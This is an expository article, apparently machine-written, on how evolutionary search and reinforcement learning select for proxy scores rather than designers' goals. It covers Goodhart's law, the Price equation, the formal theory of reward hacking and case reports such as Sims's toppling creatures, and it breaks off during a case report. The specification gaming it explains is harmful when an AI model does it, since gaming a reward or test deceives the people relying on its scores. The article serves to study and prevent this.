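# Fitness criteria as proxies in evolutionary search, and how selection games them

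## Fitness criteria and the two kinds of selection

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things by computer, modelled on biological evolution. A designer writes a rule, called the fitness criterion or fitness function, that gives every candidate design a score. A program scores a batch of candidates, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the rest and starts again on the copies. Engineers have used such searches to lay out circuits, schedule jobs in workshops and control robots. The fitness criterion almost never captures everything the designer wants. Because the program selects candidates only by score, a search can fill up with candidates that score very well but are useless.

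In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers in digital evolution, where both the genetic material and the selection process are in a computer. They think digital evolution probably most often surprises researchers by selecting for something other than what they intended, though this is the impression of experienced practitioners rather than a count.

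*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) traces evolutionary search to several computer scientists who worked on it independently in the 1950s and 1960s. John Holland at the University of Michigan developed the best-known version, the genetic algorithm, and set out its theory in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

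Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. Suppose the robot has four legs and a fixed body, and its genome is a string of twelve numbers, three for each leg, that set how far the leg swings, how fast, and at what point in the stride it starts.

1. **Population.** The program fills a hundred slots with random strings. Nearly all of these robots topple at once.
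2. **Scoring.** The program simulates each robot for ten seconds and records how many metres it covered before falling.
3. **Choice of parents.** Robots with higher scores get more offspring, under one of several schemes (below).
4. **Recombination and mutation.** The program takes two parents and swaps parts of their strings, so that a child might get its front legs from one and its hind legs from the other. This is crossover. It then nudges a few of the child's numbers at random.
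5. **Replacement.** The children take over the hundred slots, and the program goes back to scoring.

Each pass is a generation, and a run may last for hundreds of them.

The method of choosing parents determines how strongly selection favours high scorers. Mitchell and Forrest describe a scheme that deletes the worse half of the population and copies every survivor once. They also describe fitness-proportionate selection, in which a robot with score $f_i$ expects $f_i/\bar{f}$ offspring, where $\bar{f}$ is the population's average score. If the average robot covers one metre, a robot that covers four expects four offspring. Under the first scheme, that robot and its copy would fill two slots, the same number as for a robot that barely survived the cut. A third option rescales the scores before applying the proportional rule.

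The program has no information about walking at any point in this loop. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, points out that the generic part of the algorithm doesn't depend on what a genome means, because only the fitness function interprets it. An engineer can therefore use the same loop for almost any problem, but has to convey everything they care about to the loop through a single number per candidate.

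### Goal, criterion and test

The goal is what the designer wants, such as a robot that can cross a warehouse floor and come back, all day. The designer may never have written the goal down, and may not have thought of parts of it, such as that the motors shouldn't burn out or that the robot shouldn't drag its belly along the ground. The fitness criterion is the written rule, in this case the number of metres the robot covers before it falls. The test is the criterion as applied, with a particular simulator, a perfectly flat floor and a ten-second limit. The evaluator is whatever runs the test and returns the score. Here it is a program, but it could be a person watching videos.

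A fitness test can reward bad behaviour because its criterion is flawed or because the trial is too short. Suppose the criterion is distance travelled before falling. A controller might make all four legs kick at once, throwing the robot two metres forward onto its face. In an early population where every other robot topples on the spot, that may well be the top score. The fault is in the criterion, since even a perfect simulator would measure the same two metres. Another controller might produce a gait with a slowly growing wobble that tips the robot over in the twelfth second. The criterion would count against this gait, but the trial ends at ten seconds, before the fall. The two faults need separate repairs, because a longer trial would not change the dive's score and forbidding dives would not expose the wobble.

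Lehman and colleagues describe the same confusion as mistaking the map for the territory, with the metric as the map and the experimenter's intention as the territory. They add that criteria often leave out what experts know implicitly. Some solutions are so ridiculous that nobody thinks to exclude them.

Designers use proxies partly because scoring only the goal itself often gives no credit for partial progress. Mitchell and Forrest describe a model by Hinton and Nowlan in which a small neural network has 20 connections, each present or absent, and exactly one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) settings is right. When only a completely correct network earned credit, the search never found one. Hinton and Nowlan then left some connections undecided, tried random settings for those up to 1,000 times per network, and gave higher fitness to networks that needed fewer tries. Partly correct networks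 now earned partial credit, and the search found networks with every connection correctly fixed. The graded score worked because, in that model, a network closer to the answer needs fewer tries. A designer who scores a walking robot by the metres it travels has no guarantee that a higher score means the robot is closer to walking.

Writing a good graded score can also be as hard as solving the problem. Toffoli imagines evolving a camera from assorted materials. A function that only checks whether the device takes pictures is useless until the last part is in place, so the engineer needs one that rewards half-built cameras in a sensible order. Writing that function means supplying much of the design. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, report that Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried in 1996 to evolve schooling in simulated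 fish but could not write a function that captured schooling. The three concluded that writing one can be at least as hard as designing the controller by hand, although they also suspected that their simulation was too simple.

So designers settle for something measurable that usually goes along with what they want.

### Gaming without intention

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses two functions over the possible states $s$ of a system: $G(s)$, how good the state really is, and $M(s)$, what the measurement returns. The person in charge cannot act on $G$, so they keep only the states where $M(s) \ge c$, for some threshold $c$. For the robots, $s$ is a controller, $M$ is its score in metres, and under the blunt scheme $c$ is the score of the lowest-scoring robot kept. An exploit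 is a candidate with a high $M$ and a low $G$, or the trick that gives it that combination. Gaming is the spread of exploits under selection.

Gaming a fitness criterion requires no intent, as the dive shows. A random mutation happens to line up the starting times of the four legs. The resulting robot flies two metres where its neighbours manage half a metre, so the program gives it more offspring, most of which inherit the timing. A few generations later, most of the population dives. No robot represented the scoring rule or could have done so, since each one is just twelve numbers. The dive was also easier to find than a stable gait, because it takes one coincidence of timing, while a stable gait needs all twelve numbers to fit together. Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often functionally simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. They write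 freely of evolution "cheating" and outsmarting researchers, but they also state that evolution lacks foresight and intention, so these verbs are best read as shorthand.

Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis supports this reading. They describe four ways that optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal, and only one, which they call adversarial, requires a second agent with its own aims. Two of the others, regressional and extremal, require only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant list evolutionary selection as one form of it.

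The University of Bonn (2023) retells the story of a city that paid rat catchers for each rat tail they delivered. Soon tailless rats were running about, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The catchers understood the payment rule and changed their behaviour because of it, but a population of robot controllers can reach the same kind of result without understanding anything. An exploit in an evolutionary run is therefore evidence about the criterion and the test, not evidence that the candidate had a motive.

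### Selection with a score and selection without one

The robot search resembles horse breeding, in which breeders choose which animals to mate, perhaps the fastest or the smallest. Lehman and colleagues call the computer version digital artificial selection and say that it dominates engineering work. They contrast it with digital natural selection, which has no target outcome and no explicit fitness function. Digital organisms compete for something scarce, such as artificial nutrients, processor time to copy themselves, or storage space for their genomes, and only some last long enough to reproduce. Researchers mostly use such systems to study evolution itself. Both kinds count as evolution because both have replication, variation and differences in success.

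Selection by a score that a designer defined can more plainly be called externally set fitness, and selection in which whatever persists and copies itself becomes more common can be called survival-set fitness. Mitchell and Forrest call these "exogenous" and "endogenous" fitness. The physicist Norman Packard, in a 1989 passage that Channon and Damper quote, distinguished extrinsic adaptation, where evolution "is governed by a specified fitness function", from intrinsic adaptation, where it happens automatically through the dynamics of many interacting parts. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, instead defined extrinsic adaptation as having an explicitly specified goal and intrinsic adaptation as having none. The 1989 wording is safer here because the robot program contains a criterion, while the goal exists only in the designer's head.

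In Bedau and Packard's model, no fitness score decides which organisms reproduce. Simulated "bugs" live on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, and the program drops a heap of food at a random place every second time step. A bug can eat up to 50 units at a time. It uses 10 units per time step to stay alive and another 10 for each unit of distance it moves, and it dies when its supply reaches zero. When its supply reaches 1,000 units, it produces two offspring. Each bug's genome is a table of 1,024 entries that determines where it moves for every pattern of food it can sense nearby, and mutation alters some of the entries at reproduction.

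Bedau and Packard chose all of those numbers, but no step in their program ranks the bugs by a quality they hoped to see. A movement rule spreads if it brings in more food than moving uses up, which depends partly on where the other bugs have already eaten. In Bedau and Packard's account, the population adapts to itself as well as to its surroundings, so the conditions for success change as it evolves. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray objects that organisms in simulators with built-in selection "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

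The boundary between natural and artificial selection can blur, as in a 1987 system by Sannier and Goodman that Channon and Damper discuss. Individuals gain "strength" by eating, lose it over time, reproduce above one threshold and die below another. Food grew in two farm areas with opposite seasons. Some individuals became farmers who stayed put and others became nomads who travelled to catch both summers, though nobody had specified either way of life. Channon and Damper treat this as *partial* natural selection, with strength as the artificial part. From their description, it is hard to see how strength differs from a bug's food supply. A more useful question is whether anyone wanted the quantity that governs reproduction to stand for something else.

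Nobody chooses a fitness criterion in natural selection. Biologists do assign fitness values to organisms, but the order of events is reversed. In the robot search, the program computes a score first, and the score causes the copying. In nature, organisms survive and reproduce first, and a fitness value summarises those outcomes or predicts them from how similar organisms have fared. In Toffoli's example, natural selection required only that the cheetah have some advantage over its rivals, which stealth or a different metabolism might have supplied, even though the animal is so fast that speed now looks like the specification. Only afterwards can anyone say that the design was "for speed", whereas a breeder selecting for speed sets that criterion in advance.

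That leaves "gaming" without a plain meaning in the wild. A lineage of cheetahs that took to ambush and grew slower would not have cheated on anything, since no one was using speed to measure some other quality. A breeder who wants sound racehorses, selects on sprint times and gets fast animals with fragile legs has a legitimate complaint. Biologists do talk of organisms cheating one another, but there the loser is another organism, and no one's measurement has gone wrong. (Whether natural selection can still serve as a model for AI training is a separate dispute.)

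### Goodhart's law

When someone uses a proxy to select for a goal, the proxy's failure to track that goal is usually called Goodhart's law. The popular wording is Strathern's, from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in a glossary entry in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's *Goodhart's Law*). The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary management: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Manheim and Garrabrant, who reproduce the original, note that Campbell's law, a similar claim about social indicators, arguably came first.

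Strathern's claim that a measure "ceases" to be good once it becomes a target is too strong for evolutionary search. According to the University of Bonn's account, using a proxy creates a pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but this pressure need not make the measure useless. Distance travelled still separates robots that stay upright from robots that collapse on the spot, even when others in the population gain distance by diving. A designer also cannot tell from Strathern's claim how much of a rise in the score reflects progress toward the goal, which depends on how score and goal vary together across the candidates and on how strong selection is.

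## Why selection separates the score from the goal

In a hypothetical population of 100 candidates, 90 have a score of 10 and a goal value of 10. The other 10 are exploits, with a score of 30 and a goal value of 0. The program fills the next 100 slots with exact copies of these candidates, chosen in proportion to score, so each exploit gets, on average, three times as many copies as each of the other candidates.

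The exploits account for 300 of the total score of 1,200, so they take 25 of the 100 new slots. The mean score rises by 25%, from 12 to 15, but the mean goal value falls by a sixth, from 9 to 7.5. A designer who looks only at scores sees the improvement and misses the decline.

| Generation | Share of exploits | Mean score | Mean goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | 25% | 15 | 7.5 |
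| 2 | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 28 | 1 |

Selection changed the mix of the two types here without making any individual candidate better or worse. Exploit candidates score three times as high as honest ones, so each generation triples the ratio of exploit to honest candidates, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1.

An exploit that starts out rare can therefore soon become common. A single exploit among 99 ordinary candidates would make up most of the population by the fifth generation, and one in a million would by the thirteenth. These are expected numbers, and a lone exploit can die out by chance. If the program fills its hundred slots by independent draws, that exploit leaves no copies about one time in twenty. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that one inflated score can likewise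 dominate the choice of parents in searches where a language model writes the candidates.

### The Price equation

For the general rule behind these numbers, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. In the form that appears in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), it is

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $w$ is a candidate's fitness, $z$ is one of its traits, a bar marks the population average, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average trait over one generation. According to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), the trait could in principle be anything, and researchers have even applied the equation to the selection of music loops. So $z$ can be the goal value, although the program never computes it, and $w$ can be the score, because a candidate's number of offspring is proportional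 to its score.

The covariance term measures how fitness and the trait vary together across the population. It is the average of the product $wz$ minus the product of the two averages. In the starting population, the average of $wz$ is $0.9 \times 10 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 30 \times 0 = 90$ and the product of the averages is $12 \times 9 = 108$, so the covariance is $-18$.

The term $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ covers changes that happen during copying. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes it as the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. The copies are exact, so this term is zero. Dividing the remaining term, $-18$, by the mean score gives $\Delta\bar{z} = -18/12 = -1.5$, the fall from 9 to 7.5.

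The division by $\bar{w}$ comes from tracking each type's share of the population, as *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) sets out. A type with share $q_i$ has a share of $q_i w_i/\bar{w}$ in the next generation, so its share changes by $q_i(w_i/\bar{w} - 1)$. For the honest type that is $0.9 \times (10/12 - 1) = -0.15$, and for the exploits it is $+0.15$. Multiplying each change by the type's goal value and adding the results gives $-0.15 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 0 = -1.5$ again.

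When $z$ is the score itself, its covariance with the score is its variance, which is 36 here, so the mean score rises by $36/12 = 3$, from 12 to 15. Because a variance can't be negative, the expected mean score never falls under proportional selection with exact copying, whatever happens to the goal. The change in the mean goal value depends on its covariance with the score, which can have either sign. Here that covariance is $-18$, so the mean goal value falls by half a point for each point gained in mean score ($-18/36 = -0.5$).

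With mutation, the transmission term matters too. Suppose copying errors reduce the goal value of each honest candidate's offspring by 0.4 on average. The term is $0.9 \times 10 \times (-0.4) = -3.6$, which adds $-0.3$ to the change, so the mean goal value drops to 7.2 instead of 7.5. This loss comes from faulty copying and would occur even with a perfect criterion.

The exchange rate holds for only one generation. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that nobody can iterate the Price equation from averages alone, because the next step needs the whole distribution. Even the sign of the covariance can change. Suppose the population starts with 50 feeble candidates (score 2, goal value 2), 40 good ones (score 10, goal value 10) and 10 exploits (score 30, goal value 0). The covariance is $+2$, and the mean goal value rises from 5 to 5.25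 as good candidates replace feeble ones. By then the exploits hold 37.5% of the slots and the covariance is about $-36$, so the mean goal value falls to 3.06 in the next generation. Over the same two steps, the mean score keeps rising, from 8 to 16.5 to about 23.5. A designer who saw the goal value rise after the first generation would have good evidence that the criterion worked, even though it would fail in the next generation.

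### Errors in the score

Exploits are an extreme case. A score can also be off because the test is noisy, for instance when a robot happens to start on a lucky foot. Suppose score = value + error, where value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What is a candidate with a score of 4 really worth? Value and error have the same distribution, so neither has a better claim to the 4, and each contributes 2 on average. More generally, if the two have variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected value at score $s$ is

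$$s\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The designer should expect the winner to be worth only half its score. More selection still helps, because every extra point of score adds half a point of value, however high the score goes.

That depends on the error being normally distributed, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose instead that the error has a heavy tail, with a probability of $1/x^2$ of exceeding any $x$ above 1. An error above 100 then occurs about once in 10,000 tries, while a normally distributed value of 100 practically never occurs. So a candidate that scores 100 almost certainly has an ordinary value and a very large error. A candidate's expected value is about 1 at a score of 4, 0.3 at 10 and 0.03 at 100, compared with 2, 5 and 50 if the errors are normal.

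El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether Goodhart's law holds depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal.

Whether selection does harm depends on the baseline. In the heavy-tailed example, a designer who insists on scores of 100 does worse than one who settles for 4, but neither does worse than picking at random, since the average unselected candidate is worth 0. When the error is independent of the value, keeping only the candidates above some threshold can't push the expected value below that of the unselected population, because a more valuable candidate is always at least as likely to pass. The worked population does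 fall below its starting point, which is possible because its errors aren't independent of value. The gap between score and goal value is 0 for the honest candidates and 30 for the exploits, which are worthless. Random noise can make selection ineffective, but selection lowers the expected value below the baseline only when there are exploits or some other link between high error and low value.

### Goodhart's four mechanisms

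Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy names these cases. The noisy score is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal and the winners are worth less than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this form is the easiest to overcome because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example with normal distributions, the correction is to halve every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so the program would copy the same candidates. The correction makes the designer's expectations more accurate, but it changes which candidates are selected only if some scores are noisier than others.

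In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates out of the range where score and goal were correlated. The population with 50 feeble candidates is a small example. Score and goal value agree perfectly between scores of 2 and 10, but are unrelated at 30. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

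*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises causal Goodhart as the case where the relationship between proxy and goal isn't causal, so changing one may not affect the other. A designer might notice that the best walking robots lift their feet high, and start scoring robots on foot height. The search would then produce robots that stand still and wave a leg in the air. Adversarial Goodhart doesn't arise among the robot controllers because it needs a second agent.

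One run can involve several of these at once. The label is useful mainly for the repair it suggests. Repeated trials reduce noise, but they don't help with a creature that scores well by waving its leg, because it reliably gets that score.

### When a proxy reward can't be hacked

A designer might hope to avoid all this by choosing a cruder but safe criterion. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns behaviour from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. Its value $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions, say the true one and a proxy, are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

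$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Some change of policy improves one measure and worsens the other. In the worked example's population, replacing an honest candidate with an exploit does this.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy score while lowering the true value. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy, 1 to 0, but loses on true value, 1 to 2. Rewarding rooms equally when their true values differ can also be safe or unsafe. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is unsafe, because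 cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen alone on the proxy, 2 to 1, but loses on true value, 2.5 to 3. Roughly, omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted, combined, matters less than any one thing the proxy counts.

The main theorem, however, shows that if policies may randomise freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same value and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

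The argument is easiest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and then stick to the result. A proxy is nontrivial if it doesn't give every policy the same value. If a nontrivial proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both the proxy and the true reward, and some policy is worst on both. Mixing these two with a weighted coin can give a policy at any point between worst and best, and that point is the same on both scales. If another policy stood 60% of the way up on the true reward but only 40% on the proxy, switching from it to the 50:50 mixture would raise the proxy to 50% and lower the true reward to 50%, making the pair hackable. So in an unhackable pair every policy must stand at the same height on both scales, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend this to policies that randomise at each step, using the fact that a policy's value is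 linear in how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also assumes a set of policies with some "volume", such as the full set of randomised policies. The conclusion changes if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically. Every true reward then has a nontrivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

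This second result may be more relevant to evolutionary search, because there are finitely many possible robot controllers. Each is a string of twelve numbers, which a computer stores with limited precision. But the result offers designers little practical help. The proof starts from the true reward and alters it gradually until two policies tie, and a designer who could write down the true reward would have much less need of a proxy.

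Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the search would never encounter the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. A robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would rank low on a dishwashing proxy and high on the true reward, but a search is very unlikely to find it by accident. Optimising a hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a given search is to reach a bad pair of policies, or how much true reward it would lose.

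*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a definition closer to those questions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions.

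Applied to populations, it classifies the examples above sensibly. In the population with 50 feeble candidates, score and goal value are positively correlated at first, so the score was a reasonable choice, but optimising it fully leaves a population of exploits worth 0, well below the initial 5. In the 90:10 population the correlation is negative from the start, so the score was not a reasonable proxy at all, though the designer could only have known this by measuring the goal.

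### Selection for a property and selection of it

The covariance in the Price equation carries no information about causes. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes, a trait might cause high fitness, high fitness might cause the trait, or a third factor might cause both. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, a distinction he restates in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average, for whatever reason.

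His illustration is a toy that sorts objects through a filter. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's retelling, all the holes are round and every round marble in the batch happens to be red, so only red marbles come out at the bottom. This is selection of red marbles but selection for roundness, because a green round marble would have gone through too.

In the worked population there is selection for a high score, because the score causes the copying, and selection of worthlessness, because the high scorers happen to be worthless. A candidate's goal value has no effect on whether it is copied. This is also true when a search goes well. If engineers evolve robots on distance covered and get good walkers, the program selected for distance, and walking spread because those robots covered distance by walking. A designer who claims to have "selected for walking" is describing their hopes, or at best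 a correlation between walking and distance that held in that search.

### Fodor's breeders

Fodor thought the distinction caused serious trouble for Darwin. In the London Review of Books essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007), he asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The two traits always occur together in the Arctic, which raises the question of what could make it true that selection favoured one of them. He argued that breeding doesn't raise this problem because "breeders have minds" and anyone can ask them what they were breeding for, whereas natural selection has no mind. Fodor concluded that Darwin's analogy between breeding and natural selection is seriously misleading, and that the theory can't explain traits by what they were selected for.

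Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, lays it out in steps. If there is selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanies it, some claims about what would have happened if the traits had occurred separately must be true. Only an intentional agent or laws about selection-for could make those claims true. Natural selection is mindless, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini hold that there are no such laws. They conclude that there can't be selection for one of the traits and not the other.

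Sober accepts that natural selection is mindless and that the what-if claims must hold, but he denies that only a mind or an empirical law could support them. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise. If an experimenter could remove either trait and leave the other, the organisms' survival would show which one mattered. Geneticists do something similar when they knock out one of two genes that always occur together. Although the experimenter has a mind, the experiment reveals a causal fact about a mindless process. Biology also has general models of when selection favours a trait. In one simplified model from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, if mating is random, sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, and males are in excess, selection favours producing daughters.

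In a letter to the London Review of Books, Daniel Dennett replied to Fodor using Fodor's own example of a by-product: spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces that appear wherever arches hold up a dome. Dennett argued that the concept of a by-product depends on there being adaptations, because spandrels come along with arches only if the arches were selected for. Fodor responded that this missed the question, which was whether such an account works where there is no architect. Fodor seems right on that narrow point, because Dennett did not explain in his letter what makes something an adaptation, as Sober's causal definition does.

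Sober reports that Ned Block and Philip Kitcher thought the argument, if accepted, would mean that science can't separate cause from correlation anywhere. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied this, saying that we can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Sober replies that they can't accept this for drinks and deny it for selection, since "selection for" just names a causal relation of that kind. Kitcher had already made a more modest reply in a letter with the biologist Jerry Coyne. If all the lucky pale bears happened to be born on a Thursday, nobody would think that bears were selected for Thursday births. So even if biologists can't separate whiteness from camouflage, it doesn't follow that they can never tell which of two correlated traits was selected for.

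Sober has the stronger argument on whether the causal facts exist. (Fodor later denied that the book rejected them, and said its thesis was that there can be no *theory* of selection-for.) But the replies don't refute one of Fodor's observations, which also applies to fitness tests. Selection can't favour one trait over another if the two always occurred together in the organisms' actual history. If every big peacock tail a peahen meets is also colourful, her choices can't favour size over colour.

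Fodor treated breeders as special because they decide which animals to mate and can say why. In a genetic algorithm, a person writes the fitness criterion, but a mindless program applies it. Asking the designer what the search was for will reveal the goal but not why a given candidate left offspring, just as asking the toymaker about colour wouldn't change which marbles fall through. In this respect, Fodor's distinction puts the genetic algorithm with natural selection, even though people rightly call it artificial selection.

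The designer has an advantage over the biologist because the code shows the immediate cause of copying. But it doesn't show which features of a candidate produced the score. In a ten-second trial, a wobbling gait that topples in the twelfth second can score as well as a stable one. Because the trial can't distinguish lasting stability from ten seconds of stability, selection can't favour the first over the second, however clearly the designer intended it. Someone has to run a longer trial to distinguish them, which is Sober's experiment applied to robots.

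Breeders get by-products even when they know what they want. Fodor himself describes a Russian experiment in which some thirty generations of selection for tameness in silver foxes also produced floppy ears, short curly tails and piebald coats. But a breeder who sees a lame foal among the fast ones can decline to breed from it without ever having written a rule about lameness. An automatic score without such a rule will pass the foal every time.

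### When theory predicts no harm

A bad proxy does little damage under some conditions, the simplest being that no exploit is within reach. The Price equation sums only over the candidates that exist, so an exploit that no candidate has contributes nothing to the covariance. Suppose an exploit needs a combination of mutations that occurs in one child per million. A run of 500 generations with 100 candidates each produces 50,000 children and has about a 5% chance of finding it. A run with a million children has a 63% chance. A criterion that works in small searches can therefore fail in a large one, even though its wording hasn't changed. An exploit that is easy to reach, such as the robot's dive, is likely to appear even in a small search.

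Weak selection also helps, mostly by delaying the exploits. Adding 90 to every score in the worked population gives honest candidates 100 and exploits 120. The covariance is still $-18$, but the mean score is now 102, so the goal value falls by 0.18 in the first generation instead of 1.5. The exploits' odds grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation instead of 3, and they need 13 generations to pass half the population, a share they had reached in two. They still become the majority if the run continues long enough, and weak selection also slows the spread of genuine improvements.

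Weak selection can stop a fragile exploit outright. If mutation breaks a fraction $u$ of the exploits' offspring and leaves honest candidates alone, the exploits' odds are multiplied by $3(1-u)$ each generation under the original scores, so they spread unless more than two thirds of the offspring break. With the flattened scores, breaking just over one in six is enough to stop them. Skalse and colleagues draw a compatible conclusion from their theorem, which is that because unhackable proxies are so rare, anyone who optimises a reward has to prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimisation.

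The remaining case is a criterion tightly tied to the goal. If score and goal value never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any candidate the search can reach, then replacing a candidate with a higher-scoring one lowers goal value by at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard the program selects. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the loss is at most one point. In the worked population $\varepsilon$ is 30, so the bound is useless because the loss could be as large as 60 points. A good correlation in the current population doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because it is an average over the candidates present, and score and goal value could differ much more for a later candidate.

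## Case reports from digital evolution

In the best-documented cases of gaming, researchers found the gap between score and goal only after candidates that exploited it had filled the population. Many of these cases come from the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked their field's mailing lists for surprising results, received 90 submissions and printed 32. Some of the 32 describe unexpected good solutions or parallels with biology rather than gaming. In the gaming cases, the flaw was in the fitness criterion, the test conditions, the simulator or the laboratory equipment.

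### Faults in the criterion

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

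Rough arithmetic shows why selection favoured height. When a rigid tower of height $h$ tips over about its foot, its centre ends up $h/2$ to one side, which gives an average velocity of $h/20$ over ten seconds. A 10-metre tower therefore scores half a metre per second without any working joints. Each small increase in height raises the score slightly, so height is easier to evolve by gradual improvement than a gait.

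Anyone who watched the creatures could see the trick. Sims stopped it by letting each creature settle before the program began to reward motion, so the energy stored in a tall stance no longer counted. Like the walking robot's dive, the fall would have scored just as well in a perfect simulator, so the criterion was at fault. The short trial made the problem worse. In a 100-second trial, a fall would have scored a tenth as much, while a steady walker would have scored the same.

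Other faulty criteria took an expert to spot. Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They used a standard criterion from geology, based on how the waves align, and were delighted with the scores. Then a specialist saw that the winning layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. In a search for lens systems, Christian Gagné and colleagues got a design that met every formal specification and beat the likely optimum from an earlier paper by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

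### A pattern in the test

In 2015, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published a study of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their simulated animals met each object several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating it. The program reassigned which objects were edible in every generation, so an animal could not inherit this knowledge and had to learn it during its life.

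The networks that scored best had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animal could sense. They seemed to learn which objects were poisonous without perceiving them. The researchers found that their program always alternated food and poison, so a network needed only to refuse the next item after a reward and eat it after a punishment. That rule is always right if the items alternate, but right only half the time if they come in random order.

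The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order, without changing the fitness criterion, which had been correct all along. The scores alone would not have revealed the fault, because successful learning would have produced the same scores. Someone discovered it by examining the networks.

### Errors in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Controllers scored well if they stopped the plane with little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but he had nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

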